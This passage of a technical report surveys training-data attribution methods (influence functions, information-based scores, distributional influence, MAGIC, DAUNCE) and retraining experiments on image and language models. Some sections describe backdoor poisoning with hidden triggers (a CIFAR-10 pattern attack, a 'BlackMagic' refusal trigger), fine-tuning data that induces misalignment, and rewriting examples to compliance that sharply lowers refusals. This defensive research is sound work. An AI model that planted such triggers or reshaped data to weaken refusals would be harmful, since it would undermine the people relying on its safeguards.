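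The magnitude does not depend on the labels, as the appendix concludes, but the sign does. Suppose the model's output is 0.8 on a query whose label is 1, and 0.7 on a training image with the same output gradient. For simplicity, let the gradient and the Hessian both equal 1. The table shows the score for each of the training image's two possible labels. Positive scores indicate helpful examples.

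| Training label | Residual | Influence | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.14 | −1 |

The wrong label more than doubles the size of the plain influence score. RelatIF removes that increase but still shows that the example works against the query's label. Information loss is the same in both rows.

According to the appendix, RelatIF's sign lets users separate helpful examples from harmful ones. This is true of RelatIF but not of the appendix's final expression, which is $\rho$ alone. The sign of $\rho$ shows only whether the two output gradients point the same way.

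The argument also requires a single output, as the appendix states. A classifier with three classes has three residuals per example. If it gives the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the residuals are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) when the first class is correct and (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) when the second is. These vectors are not multiples of each other, so changing the label can change the magnitude of RelatIF as well as its sign.

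Information loss and RelatIF differ in another respect. Substituting $\rho$ into the formula for removing a single example gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{loss}} = \tfrac12\ln\left(1+\rho^2\,\frac{h}{1-h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the variance that remains at the training example, divided by $\sigma^2$. Statisticians call this quantity leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high for unusual inputs, where the fit depends heavily on one example. With $\rho = 0.5$, an example with leverage 0.1 scores 0.014 nats and one with leverage 0.9 scores 0.589. RelatIF would rank them equally. Tailor and colleagues note this difference too. Their score therefore removes the effect of odd labels, but an odd image can still rank high.

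### Duplicates and the noise setting

Tailor and colleagues present their criteria as a way to avoid counting near-copies repeatedly when summing influence scores. A small calculation from the definitions shows that whether this works depends on the noise variance.

Suppose a training set consists of three images, two of them identical. The output gradient is (1, 0) at each of the identical images, (0, 1) at the third and (1, 0.8) at the query. An auditor wants the pair of training images with the highest score.

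| Pair | Loss, $\sigma^2=1$ | Gain, $\sigma^2=1$ | Loss, $\sigma^2=100$ | Gain, $\sigma^2=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 0.352 | 0.261 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| One copy and the third image | 0.278 | 0.347 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |

At low noise, information gain favours the diverse pair because a second copy adds little to the first. Information loss instead favours the two copies, since removing only one leaves the other in place. An auditor who wants to know what removal would do should prefer information loss, because deleting one copy of a harmful page achieves little.

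At high noise the criteria agree, and Tailor and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As $\sigma^2$ grows, the inverse matrix in the variance formula approaches $\mathbf{I}/\sigma^2$, and both scores approach

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{k}_{S*}\|^2}{2\,k_{**}\,\sigma^2}.$$

They use this result to justify replacing information loss with information gain, which does not require conditioning on nearly the whole training set. But the numerator is a sum of squared similarities to the query, so each example contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the set, and the limit no longer corrects for duplicates. In the table, both criteria choose the two copies at $\sigma^2 = 100$.

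Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, also minimise posterior variance, in their case at a single prompt, to choose examples for fine-tuning a language model for that prompt. When a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children, nearest-neighbour search returns two sentences about his age, whereas their method returns one about his age and one about his children. They report that a larger value of the parameter corresponding to $\sigma^2$ favours relevance, and a smaller value favours diversity.

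### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Finding the best set exactly is hopeless, because there are about $10^{120}$ ways to choose 50 images from 5,000. Tailor and colleagues select greedily instead. Given the set $A$ chosen so far, the rule for information gain adds the example $x$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\left(v_{x*}^{A}\right)^2}{\sigma^2 + v_x^{A}},$$

where $v_{x*}^{A}$ is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and the query after training on $A$, and $v_x^{A}$ is the variance at $x$. Choosing an image reduces the covariance between its near-copies and the query, so they score lower in the next round.

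According to the paper, information gain is submodular, meaning an example never adds more information to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. If so, a 1978 theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The paper acknowledges that information loss has no such guarantee.

The claim for information gain is too strong. In the three-image example with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the third image adds 0.109 nats on its own but 0.165 nats if one of the copies is already in the set. This happens because the query's output depends on two unknown quantities, and resolving one makes the other a larger share of the remaining variance. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) therefore treat submodularity as an assumption. They prove it for Gaussian processes when every available data point is also a prediction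 target, and give a counterexample with a single target, in which two uncorrelated measurements can together provide far more information than the sum of their separate gains.

A weaker guarantee still holds, with $1-e^{-\kappa}$ in place of $1-1/e$. Here $\kappa$ is the submodularity ratio from *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), which measures how close a criterion comes to diminishing returns. In the three-image example, $\kappa$ is 0.84 for sets of two, so the guaranteed share falls from 63% to 57%. The ratio approaches 1 at high noise, but there a set's score is nearly the sum of its images' individual scores, so picking the images with the highest individual scores would work as well.

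### Search in a vector database

The greedy rule still examines every candidate in every round. To avoid this, Tailor and colleagues make two approximations. In one pass over the training data, they compress each gradient by random projection, to 4,096 numbers for the image classifiers. They also use a first-order argument to drop $v_x^A$ from the denominator. Dropping it overstates an example's effect on the variance by a fraction $v_x^A/\sigma^2$, which is small when the noise is high.

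Each round then only has to find the stored gradient with the largest squared inner product with one query vector, which is the kind of search vector databases are built for. After each choice, the method subtracts from the query vector the part that the chosen examples explain. Because the score is squared, the search must look for gradients that point in either the same direction as the query vector or the opposite one.

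The paper tests these steps on a small network that separates two CIFAR-10 classes. Once $\sigma^2$ reached $10^4$, sets chosen by information gain captured nearly all of the information loss that greedy selection could find. The version for databases closely matched exact information gain at $\sigma^2 = 10^3$. A full database implementation is left for later work.

### Removing images and retraining

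In the first of the three main experiments, Tailor and colleagues removed the examples that each method ranked highest for a query, retrained the model from the same starting values, and counted how many correctly classified queries the new model got wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a quarter of Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested 100 queries for each image collection and 50 for RTE.

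On Fashion-MNIST, removing training examples by information score caused more errors than any baseline at every set size. The information scores also led on CIFAR-10, but TRAK's results mostly overlapped with theirs. On RTE, EK-FAC influence tended to lead for small sets, and the information scores caught up for larger ones. The removals were large, reaching 1,200 images on CIFAR-10, nearly a quarter of the query's class.

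A flipped prediction is a change in the answer, so this experiment does not test whether the scores predict uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their criteria relate only indirectly to accuracy. They also tuned $\sigma^2$ by the change in margin after removal on a separate set of queries, searching from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{6}$. This range includes values that favour diverse sets and values that do not. They therefore chose which version of the confidence score to compare by its effect on the answer.

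The results also depend on the choice of candidates, because every method could remove only training examples with the same label as the query. Tailor and colleagues adopted this rule from earlier work to offset some methods' bias towards the same class, and they caution that it may amplify their results. The rule also supplies much of the information that an unsigned score lacks about whether an example supports or weakens the correct answer. Examples with the query's label mostly support the correct answer, so removing the ones most similar to the query is likely to weaken it. Without the rule, a high score could equally belong to an image from another class, and removing that image might strengthen the correct answer.

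None of the three experiments measured entropy after retraining. A direct test would be to train several models with the selected examples and several without, then compare how much the logits at the query vary within each group.

### Finding the images behind a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the training data. Tailor and colleagues stamped a small black-and-white pattern, different for each class, onto 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labeled them as the next class. The trained model misclassified nearly every test image that carried the pattern. For each of 100 such test images, each method had to find the 50 training images responsible.

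Recall@50 is the share of those 50 images that appear in a method's top 50. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on how high the first correct image ranks in each list. It is 1 if that image always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Method | Recall@50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Feature similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
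| EK-FAC influence | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |

Feature similarity scores too well for the gap between information loss and TRAK to be strong evidence for a confidence target. This baseline compares the query's activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of each training image. It uses no entropy, variance or gradients, yet it comes within 1.5 percentage points of the best score and beats information gain. Finding images with similar activations is evidently enough to score well on this task.

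It was also easier than a search of the full training set. Choosing 50 images at random from 50,000 would find 0.1% of the poisoned ones, but the reported figure for random choice is 1.1%. This fits a pool of about 5,000 images with a single label, the same restriction as in the removal experiment. Most images in such a pool show a different kind of object from the query and carry no pattern, so the poisoned ones are easier to find.

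The influence methods may have failed because their scores are proportional to the residual, which gives low scores to images that the model fits well. The attack worked almost every time, so the model had probably fitted the poisoned images closely, and clean images with larger errors could outrank them. The Gaussian surrogate's score does not include the residual, and a score with an answer target could also omit it.

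An earlier comparison shows how much such weighting can matter when the target stays the same. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) measured how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the query. The dot product of the loss gradients scored 0.701, and their cosine scored 0.996. Influence functions scored 0.372, and RelatIF raised this to 0.779. Tailor and colleagues included neither gradient cosine nor RelatIF among their baselines, so we can't tell from their backdoor results how much of the benefit comes from the entropy target and how much from removing the residual.

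### Training on a few hundred images

In the last experiment, Tailor and colleagues used the scores to choose small training sets. With each method, they picked the 100 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images scored as most relevant to 500 test images, then trained a new model on the selection and measured its accuracy on the rest of the test set.

| Selection method | Accuracy with 500 images |
|---|---|
| Information gain | 35.3% |
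| Random choice | 30.8% |
| EK-FAC influence | 23.2% |
| TRAK | 15.7% |

With 1,000 images, information gain reached 44.2% and random choice 40.8%. Information loss did markedly worse than information gain, as the three-image example suggests. Information loss favours sets that are hard to replace, which can contain many near-copies, while a small training set has to cover as much as possible.

Much of the gap between the baselines and the information-based methods arose because the baselines selected too many images from some classes. When Tailor and colleagues required equal numbers from each class, all of the baselines improved substantially, and the strongest often overtook information loss, though not information gain. The baselines also averaged their scores over the 500 queries and selected the highest-scoring images, whereas information gain chose each image based on the ones already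 selected. Its remaining advantage could therefore come from avoiding redundancy rather than from measuring entropy. A fair test would compare information gain with a greedy method that targets the model's answer.

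## Data that shifts the average answer and data that makes it vary

Because training involves random choices, training the same network twice on the same data gives two different models. One might answer "Sydney" with probability 0.97 and the other "Canberra" with probability 0.6. Removing a training example therefore changes the distribution of answers across runs. It can shift the average answer or make the answers vary more or less from run to run.

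Information loss, the entropy score from the image classifier experiments, is calculated from the spread of a Gaussian surrogate built around one trained network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead use the spread across actual training runs, in a framework they call distributional training data attribution.

### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

Let $X$ be the attribution target after a training run on all the data, and $Y$ the target after a run without example $z$. Both are random quantities. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the influence of $z$ as any measure of the difference between their distributions, and give three examples:

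- Mean influence is $\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$.
- Variance influence is $\operatorname{Var}(Y)-\operatorname{Var}(X)$, which is positive if removing the example makes the outcome less predictable.
- Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to produce the other.

The squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians on a line is the squared difference in their means plus the squared difference in their standard deviations, so it reflects both kinds of change. Suppose the margin of "Sydney" has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, and an auditor considers deleting one of two pages.

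| | Mean after deletion | Standard deviation after deletion | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence | Runs with Sydney below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Page B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 18% |

Page A ranks first by mean influence, but deleting page B is about eight times as likely as deleting page A to produce a model that gives Sydney a probability below 50%.

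### Predicting the retrained models

Measuring these influences directly takes many training runs on the full data and many more for each example removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid the additional runs by estimating where each finished run would have ended without the example. Like Ilyas and Engstrom, they use unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every step of training.

Let $r_t$ be the estimated displacement of the parameters at step $t$ if training had left out $z$. With step size $\eta_t$, batch size $B$ and average batch curvature $H_t$, it follows the rule

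$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,b_t\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t),$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. The displacement starts at zero. Each time $z$ appears in a batch it pushes the parameters, and the last term undoes that push. The first term shrinks the existing displacement in steep directions, where the other examples pull the parameters back. At the end of training, multiplying the displacement by the target's gradient gives the predicted change in the target.

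Repeating this for many runs gives one sample of the target with the example and one without. The method needs no retraining, but it must maintain a vector with one entry per model parameter for each example or group. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 small networks to predict the strength of concrete, then used the method to predict the networks' outputs with a random tenth of the data removed. The predicted outputs were closer than the original outputs to those of networks retrained without that data, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

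A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what a prediction of variance requires. If run $k$ ends with target $m_k$ and the predicted change from removal is $g_k$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(m+g)-\operatorname{Var}(m) = 2\operatorname{Cov}(m,g)+\operatorname{Var}(g).$$

If removing a training example has the same effect in every run, the variance doesn't change. The variance grows when the removal raises the target most in runs where it was already high. Suppose three runs end with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted changes are −1, 0 and 1. The new margins are 0, 2 and 4, so the mean is still 2, but the sample variance rises from 1 to 4. Averaging the three predicted changes gives zero, which would wrongly suggest that the example had no effect.

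### Influence functions as the limit of long training

Unrolled differentiation takes a lot of computation, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions can approximate it. If training continues long enough and ends at a local minimum, the displacement converges to the influence function's estimate at that minimum, plus a possible component in directions where the loss is flat. Adding each model's influence estimate to its parameters therefore gives an approximate sample of the retrained models.

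Unlike the usual derivation, this one allows many minima, but it has other conditions. The loss must be smooth, the step sizes must shrink towards zero at a suitable rate, and the parameters must stay bounded. The removed example must not pull the model in directions where the total loss is flat. Nonzero curvatures must be bounded away from zero, and gradient descent near a minimum must converge quickly enough.

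In a second theorem, the trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, so a model's probability falls exponentially with its loss. When nearly all the probability lies on the lowest-loss models, influence functions give the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one, as measured by KL divergence.

Real training stops early and rarely meets all of these conditions. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The component in flat directions barely changed the predicted outputs.

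A removal can also change the spread by changing how many runs end near each minimum. The theorems leave this out because they cover only small shifts around each minimum. If deleting a page sent half of all runs to a distant minimum where the model answers "Canberra", influence estimates computed at the old minima could miss the change.

### Different data for the mean and the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained many models on a synthetic regression with one input variable and compared their outputs at a test point. Removing the training point $x_{30}$ shifted the average output the most. Removing $x_{31}$ shifted it only modestly but sharply increased the disagreement between runs. The point $x_{31}$ had the largest Wasserstein influence, but a search based on average effects would have missed it.

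They also looked for variance effects in a small network that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. They used influence functions to find training examples whose removal should make the measured output less variable, and retraining without those examples confirmed a large change in variance with little change in the mean. Information loss could not have identified such examples because it is never negative.

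To see how often the rankings differ, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data in 20 ways and trained 50 models after each removal. They ranked the 20 removals by each kind of influence. The footrule distance in the table is the total number of places the removals move between two rankings, with a maximum of 200. The last row, calculated for this report, gives the values expected from unrelated rankings.

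| Rankings compared | Shared top tenth, concrete | Shared top tenth, digits | Footrule, concrete | Footrule, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of mean influence and Wasserstein influence | 47% | 54% | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Size of mean influence and variance influence | 8% | 11% | 129.7 | 106.3 |
| Unrelated rankings | 10% | 10% | 133 | 133 |

For the concrete dataset, knowing which removals shift the average output barely helps predict which ones change its variance. Some of this disagreement may be noise. With 50 runs and roughly Gaussian outputs, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 20%, which could hide the effect of removing a tenth of the data.

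In the same benchmark, only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance; influence functions did not, even with the exact Hessian. The MNIST result is compatible with this, because the effects of removing examples chosen for an extreme predicted effect are easier to predict than the effects of random removals. It shows that influence functions can find some data that affects variance, but not that they can reliably rank data by its effect on variance.

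### Why leave-one-out scores look unreliable

Earlier studies often found almost no correlation between the predicted effect of removing one example and the result of retraining without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of outcomes, so large chance differences between two training runs can hide its effect.

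The size of the problem follows from basic statistics. Suppose the true average effects of different removals have a standard deviation of $s$, the target varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the auditor averages $R$ runs per removal. Even a perfect forecast of the average effects would reach a correlation of only about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/R}}.$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.10 for one run, 0.71 for 100 runs and 0.89 for 400. A correlation near zero after one retraining per example is therefore weak evidence about the attribution method.

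Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same pattern on the concrete data. They removed four examples, one at a time, and trained with 500 random seeds for each removal. In individual runs, the correlation between prediction and result was near zero, but it approached 0.9 when both were averaged over hundreds of seeds. Because the higher correlation is based on only four removals, it shows that a signal exists but is a poor estimate of the method's general accuracy.

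Fixing the seed is another way to deal with noise, and Ilyas and Engstrom obtained very accurate predictions this way. However, these predictions are about what one particular run would have produced, rather than what a new run would produce. Approximate methods can also fail to predict a particular run, because a tiny change in the data can lead it to a different minimum even when its random choices are fixed.

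Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the two approaches by pruning CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer. They trained ten models and removed 5,000 images that influence functions marked as harmful to validation loss. Removing a separate set for each seed improved test accuracy, but removing one shared set, chosen by the average score across the ten models, improved it more on average. If influence functions predicted individual runs perfectly, the separate sets should have done at least as well. They conclude that influence functions describe the distribution of training runs better than a single run. But averaging also cancels errors in the scores, which could produce the same advantage.

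### What the linear datamodeling score tests

The linear datamodeling score reduces the noise problem by removing many examples at once, which makes the true effects larger. It checks whether the summed scores put random subsets in the right order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret it as a test of mean influence and propose versions that rank subsets by variance or Wasserstein influence instead.

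A high score therefore does not show that a method can identify data that make the outcome vary. Suppose every run on the full data ends with a margin of 1, but after some of the data are removed, half of the runs end at 3 and half at −1. The mean margin is still 1, so the average effect to predict is zero, even though half of the new models favour a different answer.

The score also misses errors of scale because it tests only order, and those errors can ruin a prediction of variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that EK-FAC influence needed rescaling before its predicted distributions looked reasonable. The rescaling did not change the ordinary score but slightly improved the Wasserstein and variance versions.

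Comparing scores between papers is also risky. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* prints a formula that correlates results across queries within each subset, whereas Park and colleagues correlate them across subsets for each query. The first paper's scores varied substantially between repeats with different seeds, and the scores of its different methods mostly rose and fell together. The paper suggests that the score may be unreliable or that influence functions may miss the true effects of individual examples. Each subset had only one training run per repeat, so ordinary noise between runs may also explain part of the variation.

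### Two methods that use variation as a tool

DAUNCE and Bayesian influence functions both estimate how training data influences an answer by creating many versions of a model, though the versions come from different sources. Neither method is meant to explain why answers vary.

For DAUNCE, Pan and colleagues fine-tune copies of one trained model on random subsets, randomly perturbing each example's gradient, and take the covariance of the losses across the copies. The proof that this approximates an influence function assumes perturbations with a variance of 1, but the algorithm uses uniform perturbations with a variance of 1/3. This difference changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

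Bayesian influence functions need no extra fine-tuned copies. They start from a posterior over models. Giving example $i$ a little more weight favours the models with a low loss $\ell_i$ on it, and the posterior average of a target $\phi$ then changes at the rate

$$-\operatorname{Cov}\left(\ell_i,\phi\right).$$

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that applying it requires only samples from the posterior. Sampling every plausible network is infeasible, so the method adds a penalty for distance from the trained parameters and explores nearby models with noisy gradient steps. To first order, the result is the damped influence function, with the penalty's strength as the damping.

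On CIFAR-10, DAUNCE had higher linear datamodeling scores than TRAK and LoGra, another method that compresses gradients, and was comparable to EK-FAC influence. It scored 0.130 when Pan and colleagues used correlations between losses and 0.124 when they used covariances. The curve they fitted to their results levels off at 0.16 and comes within 10% of that value at about 27 copies.

Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 mathematics examples and removed up to 3,000 of those that DAUNCE scored highest. Accuracy on test problems the model had solved fell further than when LoGra chose which examples to remove. On an instruction-following task with an 8-billion-parameter model, DAUNCE did slightly worse than LoGra after 5,000 removals and much better after larger removals.

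A simplified version works through a fine-tuning service, without access to the model's gradients. Pan and colleagues used it on OpenAI models fine-tuned with 5,000 examples, including 500 poisoned ones that paired the trigger word "BlackMagic" with a refusal. For the triggered queries they display, the top-ranked examples consistently included poisoned ones. They give no recall figure for this test, and a simple text search for the trigger word would also have found the poisoned examples.

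Bayesian influence functions matched EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 within the margin of error, though they took about five times as long on that small model. On the language model Pythia-2.8B, they were about a hundred times faster for a small number of queries, but that comparison measured only computing resources. In the language model test that involved retraining, which used a 14-million-parameter version, they scored 0.110 after a wide search over settings, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain product of gradients, with standard deviations all above 0.1. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of sampling, and the conference slides list the choice of settings as an open problem.

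The posterior samples could also serve a confidence target. Applying the covariance rule to the variance of $\phi$, a step the paper does not take, gives the rate of change

$$-\operatorname{Cov}\left(\ell_i,\,(\phi-\mathbb{E}[\phi])^2\right).$$

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this is proportional to the negative of the squared posterior covariance between the outputs at the example and the query. It does not depend on the training label, and extra weight on an example never raises the variance, as with information loss. Neither has to be true in a neural network. But the samples all lie near one trained model, and how far they spread depends partly on the strength of the penalty, so their variance is not the variance between training runs.

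### Whether a behaviour would recur

Variance between training runs shows whether a behaviour would return if the developers trained the model again, which neither the deployed model's answer nor its entropy can show. Suppose the deployed model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97, with an entropy of 0.15 nats. Ten retrained models might all do the same, or six might give Sydney 0.97 while four give Canberra 0.97 and Sydney 0.02. Each model has an entropy of 0.15 nats in both cases, but the entropy of the ten models' averaged predictions is 0.15 nats in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

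If the second group is typical, the "Sydney" answer would disappear in four out of ten retrainings on exactly the same data. An auditor who deleted the travel pages, retrained once and saw "Canberra" would therefore have little evidence that the pages caused the "Sydney" answer. A removal test needs several runs with the pages and several without.

If five retrained models all show a behaviour, we can conclude at the usual 95% confidence level only that it appears in at least about 55% of runs. Developers of large language models can rarely afford even five full runs. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper, but it leaves out any variation that pretraining would add, because every run starts from the same pretrained model.

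## Whether influence scores in language models match what the data does

Fine-tuning a language model takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it without some of the training data and check whether influence scores predicted the result. Nearly all of these tests use an answer target, usually a loss or a log-probability. The scores' predictions range from near perfect to no better than guessing.

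The scores can mislead an auditor in three ways, and each takes a different experiment to detect.

| Failure | Example | Experiment that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of the removal effect | The scores predict that deleting the travel pages will halve the probability of "Sydney", but it barely changes | Delete the pages, retrain and measure the target |
| Correct estimate for the wrong target | Deleting the pages makes one wording of the answer less likely, but the model still names Sydney in other words | Delete the pages, retrain and measure the behaviour itself |
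| Correct estimate for an accompanying feature | Deleting the pages makes "Sydney" less likely because they mention the city often, not because they treat it as the capital | Change only the suspected feature, then retrain |

### Near-exact influence through a whole training run

MAGIC, the method Ilyas and Engstrom use to differentiate through training, nearly eliminates poor influence estimates for a single training run with fixed random choices. It works backwards, starting with the target's gradient at the final parameters. At each earlier step, it reloads the model and the batch, records how each example's weight affected the target through that update, and carries the gradient back one more step. It then adds up the recorded effects for each example to get that example's influence.

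Ilyas and Engstrom tested whether influence scores predict the effect of removing training data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on instruction data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. When they dropped random 1% subsets of the data, the losses MAGIC predicted were on the right scale and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. Two other methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

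The main drawback is that each target needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. An auditor can average a behaviour over 300 queries and treat the average as one target, which needs one pass. But comparing an answer target with a confidence target takes two passes, whereas influence functions can add a second target with little extra computation.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model trained for a few hundred steps fixes this, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps. Accuracy also falls as the share of removed data grows towards 20%, because the method is a first-order estimate. Even if MAGIC predicted the loss perfectly, we wouldn't know whether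 the loss was the right target, or which feature of an example mattered.

### Splitting the corpus to isolate a property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the sentences with the highest influence scores contain the property that a query depends on. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence containing the property removed. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The first model probably learned those answers from the removed sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences highly.

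The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts linking two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To score a training sentence, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted its influence on a wrong version of the query ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the right version ("The boy hurt himself"). Apart from a normalisation step, this difference measures influence on the log-odds between the two versions, which is an answer target.

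Success varied widely between properties. For quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search found reflexives every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences from one corpus mentioned both entities, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia did.

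K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, did best of the three approximations on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. Each model was trained with only one random seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

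The results for facts show that an accompanying feature can dominate the scores. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked highly because the normalisation they used gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text. Such a fragment could make "Buenos Aires" a more likely answer without teaching the model which country the city is in. Subtracting the influence on a wrong answer does not solve this, because the two versions also differ in how often the model has seen each city.

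The facts were also hard to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-supported Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and just 261 of 3,221 facts met the condition for the test. Some answers improved, because without "Warsaw" as a competitor, the model could correctly choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

### Removing the influential sentences

A sentence can teach a pattern without containing it, so a low share in the top ten doesn't prove the scores are wrong. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by retraining. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, using a loss based on the margin between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They then set aside every sentence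 their filters identified as containing the pattern and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for every pattern in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12. For the five patterns common enough for a further comparison, removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. Removing a pattern's own evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another pattern's evidence.

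The results are much weaker for an assistant's general habits. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. EK-FAC, classifiers trained on the model's activations and a language model acting as judge rarely did better than random removal, though filtering did reduce refusals of harmful requests.

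Training on risky financial advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. As a check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless examples, then removed half of the mixture.

| Selection method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
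| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Filtering can therefore work when the cause is concentrated and the selection method finds it. EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than activation similarity did, yet removing the examples it selected reduced misalignment less. Finding risky examples may not be enough if those left behind can still teach the behaviour, though noise between training runs could also explain part of the difference.

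The assistant habits may come from data that the auditor did not score. Rosser and Lee found that fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out six of the seven behaviours, all but refusal, although some were weaker. They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in an earlier training stage and that almost any chat data brings them out. In that case, an attribution method will still rank some fine-tuning examples highest, even though the model learned the habit earlier. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by training from scratch and scoring the whole corpus.

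### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* separates the choice of examples from what researchers do with them. Its experiments fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples. The main behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The target was the average log-likelihood of short abstaining replies to 300 such questions.

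The researchers used EK-FAC scores to rank the examples and selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. The "helpful" ones should encourage abstention and the "harmful" ones should discourage it. The researchers deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses with stock replies that either abstained or complied. After each change, they retrained the model with the data in the same order.

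Deletion and doubling had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weight further produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
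|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

A second experiment on OLMo2-7B measured refusal of harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on the harmful prompts of the WildJailbreak benchmark, where higher is safer.

| Change | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
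|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

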